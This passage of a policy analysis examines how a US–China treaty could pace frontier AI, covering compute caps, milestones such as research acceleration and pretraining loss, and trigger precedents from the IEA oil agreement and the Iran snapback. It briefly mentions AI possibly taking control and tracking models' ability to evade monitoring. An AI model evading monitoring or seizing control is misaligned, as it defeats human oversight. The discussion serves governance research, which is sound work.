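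Gan also estimates the chance of a catastrophe when duties apply only to the leader and the follower keeps racing. The estimate is 80% with no restraint on either side. It falls to 29% if the leader pauses for 12 months and moves the freed computing power to safety research. It rises to 97% with a cap on the leader's monthly risk, and to 87% with a rule that the leader's researchers use older models. Both rules slow the leader late in its development, when its models are already dangerous, and give an unrestrained follower time to catch up.

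These figures assume, at the upper end, that unrestrained development by the leader alone carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. They also overstate the risk under individual activation, because the follower would be bound too once it crossed the milestone. The ranking of duties is more useful than the percentages. A duty that makes a country safer, if that country is considered alone, can make the world more dangerous if its rival carries on developing.

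The same model suggests that the shared safety gain from binding the follower is small for a short pause. A 12-month pause by both countries gives a 27% chance of catastrophe, two points lower than if the leader pauses alone. The follower spends those 12 months below the milestone, where the model assumes it poses no risk of catastrophe. Binding the follower reduces the risk much more if it makes a longer pause possible. The leader cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken, while a 24-month pause by both reduces the risk to 7%.

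That 7% holds only if the danger ends everywhere when the first country safely completes its development. If the follower must also get through its own dangerous period, the figure is 79%. A state considering joint activation would want to know which assumption is closer to the truth, but no evidence settles this.

### Inspections, reports and safety work

Inspections and reports do not limit the pace of research or directly change the gap between states, so activating these duties jointly gives the follower little or no help in catching up. Joint activation would still bring foreign inspectors into the follower's data centres earlier. Gan notes that inspections may expose secrets but leaves this risk out of the model. The leader probably has more technical secrets to lose, while the follower may have more to fear from revealing its weaknesses.

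Reports and audits matter mainly because other duties depend on them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every way of pacing AI, short of switching off the chips, requires auditors to know how companies use their computing power. Otherwise a company could break any rule using computing power that nobody monitors. This is another reason to have inspectors in place before the milestone. A freeze holds a state at its present level, and inspectors could hardly establish that level if they first visited after the freeze began.

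The gap also depends on what a freeze covers. Lifland warns that if a rule delays only the training of new models, researchers will keep improving their methods and accumulate unused advances. Progress could then jump when training resumes, and other countries could steal the advances in the meantime. In the two-state example, the official gap would stay at eight units while the leader's researchers developed methods that could widen it later.

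A duty to do more safety research may not slow anyone, depending on where the computing power comes from. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, but taking it from customers does not (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). In the two-country model, raising the leader's safety research to 25% of its computing power, with the increase taken from customers, cut the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 57% without reducing its lead. That would suit a leader afraid of being bound first, though its customers would have less computing power.

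Publication is a partial exception. The AI Futures Project's rule that companies publish their safety research would help the follower's researchers too. If any of that research also improved capabilities, publishing it would reduce the leader's lead, even though both states had the same duty.

Limits on the models that researchers may use are harder to classify. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes one version, which bars models above a set level of capability from doing AI research. A follower whose models are below that level can carry on. The AI Futures Project has another version, under which researchers may use only older models. This rule applies to everyone, but a follower whose staff still do most of the research would lose less from it than a leader that had handed the work to AI.

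### Moving computing power away from capability research

The most detailed plan for shifting resources is Dean and Larsen (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a November proposal for AI companies. In its main example, pacing cuts the share of a company's computing power devoted to making AI more capable from 66% to 20%. The share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the shares for misuse checks and for research that does not advance capabilities each rise from 4% to 11%. The remaining 7% is idle in both cases.

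Under the plan, a company would log every job on its chips, then use AI and human reviewers to decide which jobs contributed to capabilities. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. Any work that improves capabilities counts, even if it also improves safety. The company's own use of AI models also counts when it supports capability research.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) defend a broad definition of this kind. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but it would leave no room for safety research or for giving outsiders access to models. The broad definition makes cheating harder but not impossible, and Leicht considers limits on inputs fairly easy to game.

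Such a cap limits resources, so its effect on pace has to be estimated. A cut from 66% to 20% removes about 70% of the computing power used for capability research. In Tadepalli's formula, progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research computing power<sup>0.45</sup>. If labour stayed the same, progress would slow to about 58% of its previous pace. But AI models running on the same chips now do much of the labour. If that labour shrank in proportion, the pace would fall to about 30%.

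Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay runaway improvement by a year. They think this would most likely be too little to prevent AI from taking control, and they want governments to spend the year preparing stronger measures. A treaty that imposed this cap would therefore give states time to prepare the next treaty.

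In the two-state example, an equal percentage cap, unlike an equal rate limit, still lets the leader, whose pace would have doubled, move faster than the follower. Suppose both states start at 66%, and a 20% cap leaves each with 58% of the pace it would otherwise have had. The gap in month eight is then about 12.7 units under joint activation, compared with eight under the quarter-unit limit, and about 9.3 under individual activation. If the cap instead cuts each state's pace to 30%, the gap is about 10.4 under joint activation and 4.8 under individual activation. With either cut, joint activation lets the leader extend its original lead, though by less than with no agreement.

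### Equal percentages of unequal totals

The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), from the research organisation Forethought. Suppose the United States has 90 units and China has 10, and each uses 66% for capability research, which is 59.4 and 6.6 units. Capping that share at 20% for both countries reduces these amounts to 18 and 2. The ratio is still nine to one, and the United States still uses more for capability research than China has in total.

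Under individual activation, if an American company reached the milestone first, the United States would be cut to 18 units while China kept its 6.6. American researchers would still have almost three times as much. But individual companies train the models, and the national totals overstate any one American company's advantage. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

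The American laboratory would lose its whole advantage in research computing power if the cap applied only to it, because 20% of its larger total is about the same amount as 66% of its rival's. If the cap applied to both laboratories, the American one would keep its 3.5-fold advantage and presumably most of the speed that comes with it. The timing rule therefore matters a great deal between leading laboratories, even though the national totals suggest that the United States could accept the cap first.

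A treaty would also have to specify whether the percentage applies to each company or to the country as a whole. A national cap would let a government concentrate its whole allowance in one laboratory. Parrack considers the possibility that China could pool its computing power while the United States could not, in which case the nine-to-one ratio would be a poor guide to which country had the faster project.

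The cap would release computing power just as unequally. If 51% of each country's total served customers, American users would get about 46 units and Chinese users about 5. Parrack expects computing power to translate increasingly into AI workers across the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. A Chinese official could reasonably object that a duty to move resources into public use would strengthen the country that already had more of them.

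Limiting both countries to the same amount of computing power would affect them very differently from limiting them to the same percentage. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on the computing power that companies can use for internal research. If the cap applied to countries instead, a limit of 2 units each would restrict China exactly as much as the 20% rule does, but would leave the United States with about 2% of its total for capability research. A limit of 7 units would not require China to cut back, since it uses only 6.6, but would stop it from growing past 7.

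Parrack calculates that if China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would still have about 17 times as much as China left for everything else.

A percentage cap also loosens as companies install more chips. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 20% of the new total will equal 66% of the old one after about ten months. A fixed cap avoids this, but negotiators would need to decide whether to adjust it for faster chips. And if export controls slowed the growth of China's computing power, an equal percentage cap would give the United States a larger advantage each year.

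Measurement errors are also unequal. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic auditing method could not reliably verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of each country's computing power, the possible error in the American figure would be 5.4 units, more than half of China's total.

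## Choosing a milestone that can bind every party

Under joint activation, one company's figures can start the duties in every country, so an error in measuring the milestone affects more countries than an error in auditing a cap. The milestone therefore has to mean the same thing in each country, and states that have not reached it must be able to check that another state has. Companies should be unlikely to cross it by accident, and should find it hard to avoid by relabelling work, for example by having an engineer sign off on whatever an AI system has already decided. No measure now available meets all of these requirements.

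### The share of research that AI leads

The most literal milestone would be a set percentage of AI research being automated. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

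The share may be rising too quickly for the exact percentage to matter much. If it follows the S-shaped curve common in the spread of new technologies, starting from 1% in February, it would pass 50% about two months after August and 90% less than four months after that. Negotiators could easily spend longer than that arguing over the percentage. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, extrapolated Anthropic's published data on levels of automation and predicted that by late 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

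The harder problem is deciding what to count, because a share of tasks is different from a share of working hours or computing power. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. If AI leads a thousand small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, its share of tasks goes up even if people still make every important decision. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training.

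Simpler measures of activity make worse milestones. In June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, and a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, according to company figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic acknowledged that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In informal polls in October, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR judged that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

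More formal surveys have similar problems. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the risk from automated research, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

A developer far from the frontier could also easily cross a percentage threshold. A ten-person start-up could reach 100% by renting the leading developer's model and letting it run every experiment. If a joint clause set only a percentage, this would bind the United States and China. Negotiators would therefore also have to define a minimum size or level of capability.

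### How much faster capabilities are growing

Measuring the results of research avoids most of these accounting problems. If a company's models start improving twice as fast, it doesn't matter whether its records describe an experiment as led by a person or an AI system. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best test of this approach so far.

METR's evaluators began work at Anthropic on August 12, 2026 and finished on October 29, putting in roughly as much time as 2.5 full-time staff would have. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

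The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, depending mostly on assumptions about how difficult the test questions were. METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

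Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outside data also gave reason for doubt. IFP noted that Epoch AI, the research group that designed the index, had found no recent speed-up as of August.

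A treaty might also count only the acceleration caused by AI. METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration was highly uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. Lifland and colleagues convert METR's guess into an AI-caused speed-up of 1.7, which is close to 2<sup>0.8</sup>. If AI's share were less than half, as Tadepalli argues, the same calculation would give less than about 1.4.

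Suppose a treaty in force in October 2026 had set the milestone at twice the earlier rate of progress. Whether Anthropic had crossed it would have depended on which figure the treaty used.

| What the treaty counts | Speed-up | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | About 2 | Borderline |
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9 | No |
| Low end of the 95% interval | 1.5 | No |
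| High end of the 95% interval | 2.8 | Yes |
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | No |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | Yes |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | No |
| Only the part caused by AI (Lifland and colleagues) | 1.7 | No |

Governments that disagreed about whether the duties should start could each find a respectable analysis to support their position. The parties would therefore have to agree on the exact method of analysis when they signed the treaty, before anyone knew whom it would favour. But models are already close to the maximum score on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, so the agreed method might be useless two years later.

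They would also need a standard of proof, because the phrase "twofold acceleration" could trigger the treaty's duties at different central estimates. If the 95% interval kept its present proportions, a treaty that required the whole interval to lie above two would take effect when the central estimate reached about 2.5. A more cautious treaty that required only the top of the interval to reach two would take effect at about 1.4.

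The choice of baseline matters just as much. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A milestone set at twice the pace of the previous two years would almost have been reached then, although better training methods seem a likelier cause than automated research. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it mostly covers the period after that jump. Multiplying the two results would suggest that progress at Anthropic is now about 3.6 times as fast as before April 2024, but the two studies cover different sets of models.

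Anthropic's policy avoids the 2024 false alarm by comparing current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, but there is still no agreement on whether the company has met its threshold. In a securities filing published around the start of November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which Cotra thinks it has already crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

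A growth rate also takes time to measure. METR's main estimate used about a year of scores, and a single jump from a new model can look like a change in the growth rate. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), an informal reworking of METR's graph, fits the data fairly well with a jump at Anthropic's Mythos model followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This is weak evidence against METR's figure, but it shows that whether a twofold milestone has been reached could depend on where an analyst draws the two trend lines.

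Measuring results makes relabelling difficult, but other states would have trouble checking those results. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, a figure that a compute cap would depend on. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help competitors move faster, a concern that would apply to China above all.

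### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that looks much more precise. Developers usually train a large model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, developers reward it for good work on tasks such as coding and mathematics. *Pretraining loss* measures how well the model predicts unseen text after the first stage:

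loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

Here *N* is the number of tokens (the pieces that software splits text into), and *p* is the probability the model gave each token that actually came next. Better predictions give a lower loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.70 corresponds to a perplexity of about two. At that level, the model's uncertainty is on average about the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

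Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models this way and published OpenAI's own results as a first step. Pachocki also proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they met specified goals in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible goal is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70.

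That range is narrow. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Crossing the range would have taken about 11 months at the old rate, but takes about seven weeks at the new one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) considers it unlikely but possible that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, since OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

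Loss has two advantages as a treaty milestone. A developer can track it during training, so it is less likely to cross the limit by accident than with a measure that requires a year of later results. Loss also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. But Pachocki wants a measure of intelligence that works regardless of how far companies have automated their research. A state could cross a limit on loss with human researchers, or automate much of its research without crossing it.

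*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply in December, praises the idea but lists three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The most important is that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

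OpenAI's data also show little change in pretraining over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the company's models became much more capable. A treaty that relied on this measure could have missed that progress.

Kaplan also argued that a company could easily make its loss look worse by adjusting its training, without weakening the model. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Davidmanheim (2026) agreed that such deliberate sabotage would be easy but thought that most plausible alternatives would be even easier to game. Manipulation is a worse problem for a treaty than for a promise between companies, because a leader that kept its reported loss above the limit would postpone every other party's duties as well as its own.

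The remaining drawback is that companies would shift their efforts into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries more risk of AI behaving in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another point from the same reply, that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. That would be the build-up of unused advances Lifland warned about.

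Losses from different companies aren't comparable without adjustment. OpenAI measured loss on its own computer code, and Anthropic used its own data and units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the curves (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits each word into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two equally good models process the same passage, and one has a loss of 0.70 per token. If the other divides the passage into 20% more tokens, its loss is about 0.58 per token. On Cotra and Denain's recent trend, that difference equals about nine months of OpenAI's progress.

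Measuring loss per character instead of per token would make results largely comparable between models tested on the same text. The two governments would still have to agree on the text and its mix of languages, and keep it out of all training data. If the text leaked, a company's model could fall below the loss limit because it had memorised the text.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research. Tracking overall capability would close the biggest gap in Pachocki's proposal. METR tried to measure how much AI accelerates AI research and got results from 1.1 to 2.9, so rival governments would still need a method they can both accept.

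### The length of the tasks AI can do

Task length is easier than loss to explain to a minister. A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. IFP reports that horizons for software engineering have doubled about every seven months. A treaty could set its milestone at a time horizon of, say, one month on research tasks.

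The measured time horizon depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every seven months, those gaps amount to about three years of progress. A month-long milestone could therefore bind every party now if the test used tidy benchmark problems, or about three years from now if it used a company's ordinary work.

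Benchmark problems are easier to share between countries because they have clear answers. AI may also be improving fastest on them, since Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Real research includes many such tasks, but sharing examples would reveal what a company is working on. Long tasks are also expensive to test, because someone has to establish how long each one takes a person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

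States that had not reached the milestone could run the tests themselves on any public model, whereas they could not measure the share of research led by AI themselves. But the first model to reach the milestone would probably be unreleased.

### An agreed line and an unknown danger

Parties can define a milestone precisely without knowing where the danger begins. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how this uncertainty affects cooperation in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). In their experiment, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips, of which ten cost €0.10 each and ten cost €1 each. Every contributed chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Players could first announce nonbinding targets and pledges.

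When players knew the threshold was 150 chips, most groups reached it. Making the size of the loss uncertain, between €10 and €20, changed little. But when players knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed and groups almost always suffered the loss.

The payoffs explain why. If a group has contributed exactly enough to reach a known threshold, a player who holds back a €1 chip saves €1 but loses €15.05. If the threshold is equally likely to be any of 100 values, contributing the chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player, plus the €0.05 return, so the player gets €0.20 for a chip that costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so everyone would gain if all ten contributed, but each player does better by holding back.

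Barrett and Dannenberg's later experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), varied the width of the range. Cooperation often succeeded when the range was narrow and almost always failed when it was wide. With the 2012 payoffs, the dividing line would fall at a range of about 16 chips, where the private value of the last €1 chip equals its cost. Learning a little more about the danger might therefore not improve cooperation if the range were still too wide.

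A treaty can set a legal threshold that is much more certain than the point where danger begins. Two governments could agree on a threshold of exactly twofold acceleration even if one thought danger began at 1.5 times and the other at five. To know when their duties started, they would also have to agree on how to measure acceleration. Otherwise, a state with estimates of 1.1 and 2.9 could not tell whether acceleration had reached the threshold.

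But an exact legal line does not recreate the favourable version of the game. Crossing the known threshold in the experiment caused the loss, whereas going slightly past a treaty's line might cause no harm. Governments had already agreed to limit global warming to 2°C when Barrett and Dannenberg published their first experiment, but their pledges to cut emissions fell short of that goal. A state that doubts the danger is close will comply only if the treaty gives it other reasons to, such as reliable inspection and the expectation that its rival will stop complying if the state cheats.

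Ten students making one-off contributions are not much like two governments that can negotiate for years and watch each other's behaviour. The experiments therefore support only the fairly narrow conclusion that agreeing on a number is not a substitute for agreeing about the danger or enforcing the duties.

### Several steps or several measures

A treaty could reduce the harm from a wrong finding by setting several milestones with increasingly severe duties. For example, a speed-up of 1.5 could trigger inspections, a speed-up of two a rate limit, and a speed-up of three a freeze. Under METR's main estimate of 1.9, inspectors would then have entered both countries, but neither would have had to slow down. Even if that estimate were too high, the follower would have lost little, because inspections barely affect the gap between states. The inspectors could also collect better data before anyone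 had to decide about the rate limit.

The drawbacks are that the parties must negotiate three thresholds instead of one, with more room for dispute, and admit foreign inspectors earlier. The steps may also arrive too close together to be useful. If progress doubled in speed and then doubled again within months, the parties might still be arguing about inspections when the freeze was due. Setting the first step low would help, though the all-developers estimate of 1.4 would not have triggered inspections at a threshold of 1.5.

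Another option is to combine measures, such as the speed-up in progress, the share of research at large developers that AI leads, and overall capability after training. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these three has a 70% chance of detecting a real crossing and a 10% chance of a false alarm, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Detects a real crossing | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
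| Any one indicator is enough | 97% | 27% |
| Two of the three must agree | 78% | 3% |
| All three must agree | 34% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the three indicators looks like the best compromise. Requiring all three would miss most real crossings of the milestone, and a leading state could avoid its duties by manipulating whichever indicator was easiest to change. If any one were enough, a false reading from the least reliable indicator could bind every party.

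Combining indicators would help less than the table suggests, because their errors are not independent. The same benchmarks could distort both the capability score and the estimated speed-up, and a company that wanted to look slower could underreport on several measures at once. Each extra indicator also requires access to more of a company's records, so the most reliable milestone would probably be the most intrusive to check.

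## Establishing that a state has crossed and switching the duties on

Even if the milestone is well defined, somebody must decide that a state has crossed it, and the treaty must turn that decision into duties for the other parties. Two existing arrangements do something similar. Under a 1974 agreement among oil-importing countries, a shortage in one member can oblige the others to give up oil. Under a 2015 UN Security Council resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, one government's complaint could bring back sanctions that every country had to apply.

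### From evidence to obligation

The procedure starts when a government, an inspector or a company gives notice of signs that a state may have crossed the milestone. Inspectors then collect records, interview researchers and run tests. Whoever has the power to make the finding decides whether the state has crossed. If the finding is that it has, the parties have a fixed period to object, after which the duties take effect.

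Delay helps a leader whose research has just sped up. METR needed 78 days to assess Anthropic, a single company that had agreed to cooperate. In the earlier two-state example, a delay that long would widen the gap from 8 units to 10.6 before a freeze began. A follower that signed expecting to be frozen 8 units behind would have reason to complain, but a rushed assessment would produce more mistakes.

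The first evidence might well come from outside the laboratory. Scher and colleagues would use power consumption, supply chains and whistleblowers to look for undeclared chips, and IFP wants American intelligence agencies to develop their own ways of monitoring computing power. This evidence can justify an examination, but it can hardly support a finding that a state has crossed the milestone, because a data centre probably uses about as much electricity when AI systems choose the experiments as when people do. Governments may also refuse to share intelligence that would reveal how they got it.

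### Who decides

The simplest rule would let a state declare that it has crossed. This needs no inspectors, and that state has the best evidence. A leading state frightened by its own models might even want to declare, since doing so would slow its rivals too. But if a state stayed silent, others could not tell whether it had crossed. Its own government might not know either, unless the law required companies to report. Self-declaration is worth including as the quickest route, but the treaty also needs another way to establish a crossing.

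If any party can invoke the clause, a follower that suspects a crossing can start the duties even if the leader doesn't report it. Under joint activation the follower would also bind itself, which should discourage casual use. That restraint is weaker when the duty barely affects the follower, as with a ceiling far above its current level, and some states might allege a crossing they did not believe in. The larger weakness is that all parties would have to slow down before anyone had to show that a state had crossed.

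A technical body could establish whether a state has crossed the milestone. Scher and colleagues propose one that would coordinate inspections under a US–China Executive Council, while both countries also verified compliance independently. Experts with access to a company's records are more likely than a foreign ministry to be right and to persuade the country that did not cross. However, if their conclusion needed both governments' approval, the leading country could block it by withholding its approval.

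The remaining rule reverses that default, so that a finding stands unless a majority overturns it. In a treaty between two states, a majority means both of them, so either state could block a finding that needed majority approval. Under the reversed rule, the leader would need its rival's consent to overturn the finding. A treaty with more members can set a threshold between these extremes, as the oil importers did.

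### The oil-sharing trigger

During the oil crisis of 1973–74, industrial countries could not share supplies through their existing organisation, the OECD, without unanimous consent. Sixteen of them signed a new treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, on November 18, 1974 and created the International Energy Agency (IEA) to run it. The text published by Likumi.lv, a database of Latvian law, includes amendments up to 2022.

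Article 17 covers a shortage in a single country. It applies when a member loses, or can reasonably expect to lose, enough oil to reduce its consumption by more than 7%. Under Article 8, that member bears the first 7% itself and the others make up the rest, in proportion to how much oil they normally use. Suppose a country uses a million barrels a day and loses 120,000. It must do without 70,000, and the other members must find 50,000 by using less oil or drawing on their reserves.

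Articles 13 and 14 cover shortages across the whole group. A 7% loss obliges every member to cut its consumption by 7%, and a 12% loss obliges every member to cut by 10%. These articles resemble a milestone based on the general state of AI. Article 17 is closer to joint activation, because an event in one country creates duties for countries that had no such event.

Under Article 19, the IEA's Secretariat, its permanent staff, must make a finding when a shortage reaches the threshold. A committee of government representatives meets within 48 hours to check the data and reports within another 48 hours to the Governing Board, on which every member sits. The Board meets within 48 hours of getting the report and has another 48 hours to decide. Unless the Board votes to stop or change the measures, members must carry them out within 15 days. The time limits add up to 23 days, although the agency's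 own history gives 24.

The rules deliberately make it hard to stop the measures. The 2022 text gives each of 30 countries three general votes, plus further votes that reflect oil consumption. To reject measures for a group-wide shortage, the Board needs 68 general votes, which requires at least 23 countries, and 60% of all votes combined. To reject help for a single country, it needs 81 general votes, or 27 countries. A country seeking help therefore needs only three allies to prevent the Board from rejecting a finding in its favour, and the 42 extra votes that the United States has for its oil consumption do not affect the result.

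According to the IEA's official history, the founders gave the first decision to staff because they wanted a technical judgement and thought governments would bring in politics if they had to decide during a crisis. Governments could overrule the staff only if nearly all of them agreed.

A member that thinks the Secretariat has overlooked a shortage can request a finding under Article 21. If the Secretariat makes none within 72 hours, the member may take the matter to the committee and then the Board. The default is then reversed, and activation happens only if the Board votes for it, with 60% of the combined votes and half of the general votes cast.

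### Sweden's request

Sweden tried this in May 1979, after the Iranian revolution had disrupted oil exports. Its shortage exceeded 7%, so it met the numerical threshold. The Board found too little support for activation, sent the case back to the Secretariat and told it to consult the oil companies.

The Secretariat blamed special conditions, including a severe winter, technical problems that reduced Soviet deliveries, and Swedish price controls. The US Congress's audit office, GAO, reported in *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency* (1981) that the staff concluded there was no real emergency. They thought the shortage would end if Sweden took steps such as raising its price ceilings. Several large oil companies said they would consider helping, supplies recovered, and the Board never activated the system.

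That result was probably sensible. Swedish price ceilings were discouraging sellers, and that was little reason for other countries to ration oil. But a Swedish minister who had read only Article 17 would have expected a different result.

The Board then asked how the Secretariat makes findings. The executive director, Ulf Lantzke, replied in a letter of June 2, 1980, which the IEA later published with its main documents. He based much of his argument on the treaty's reference to a country that "sustains" a reduction, which he took to mean that the country endures one long enough for sharing to help. A test had suggested that the system would need about three months to balance supplies, so activating it for a brief shortage would be wasteful. Lantzke also excluded shortages caused by strikes, normal market forces and ordinary operating difficulties.

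None of these exceptions is in Article 17. The staff drew them from the negotiations and from their own sense of what the system was for. Officials applying an AI milestone would face similar questions. If a company's models improved at twice the normal rate for one quarter because of a single unusually good model, the officials would have to decide whether the company had "sustained" that rate. The parties would do better to answer this question in the treaty than in a letter written after the first dispute.

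Sweden's request is the only formal one recorded in the IEA's history, which runs to the mid-1990s and records no activations. In 1995 the Board adopted a policy of normally considering lighter measures, such as releasing stocks, before oil sharing. Members have since acted together without the formal trigger. In March 2026 war in the Middle East caused what the IEA (2026) called the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. The agency's 32 members unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels from their reserves. They had released about 325 million by October, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026).

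The oil agreement is good evidence that governments will accept a strict default on paper, but much weaker evidence that the default would work, because no finding has ever tested it. The agreement also had an advantage that an AI clause would lack, since a country short of oil wants a finding and will hand over its data to get one. A country that has automated its AI research may prefer not to be examined.

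### The Iran snapback

UN Security Council Resolution 2231 set an even stronger default. The Council adopted it in July 2015 to endorse the nuclear agreement between Iran and six powers: China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work, and the Council lifted the sanctions it had imposed in six earlier resolutions. The procedure for restoring them became known as the snapback.

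Under paragraph 11, any state that took part in the agreement could notify the Council if it believed another was significantly failing to meet its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one. Under paragraph 12, if the Council did not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions applied again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

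The wording of that vote reversed the effect of the veto. Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions on Iran, but to stop the old sanctions from returning they would have needed the Council to adopt a resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could veto. One permanent member could therefore send the notice and ensure that it succeeded. The Council never had to determine whether Iran had broken the agreement.

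The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear agreement, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and the Council took no action. The United States announced that the sanctions were back in force, but most other governments did not treat them as such.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their own notice on August 28, 2025, less than two months before the procedure expired. They cited Iran's enrichment of uranium far beyond the agreed limits, and offered a delay if Iran returned to talks, restored inspectors' access and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. On September 19 a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by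 the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned at the end of September 27, Greenwich time.

Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the three European countries had not properly completed the nuclear agreement's dispute procedure and had failed to meet their own commitments under the agreement. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020 and that Iran had been exceeding the limits since 2019. On October 18, when the resolution was originally due to expire, Iran, Russia and China declared that it had ended. The Western governments regarded the earlier sanctions as fully in force.

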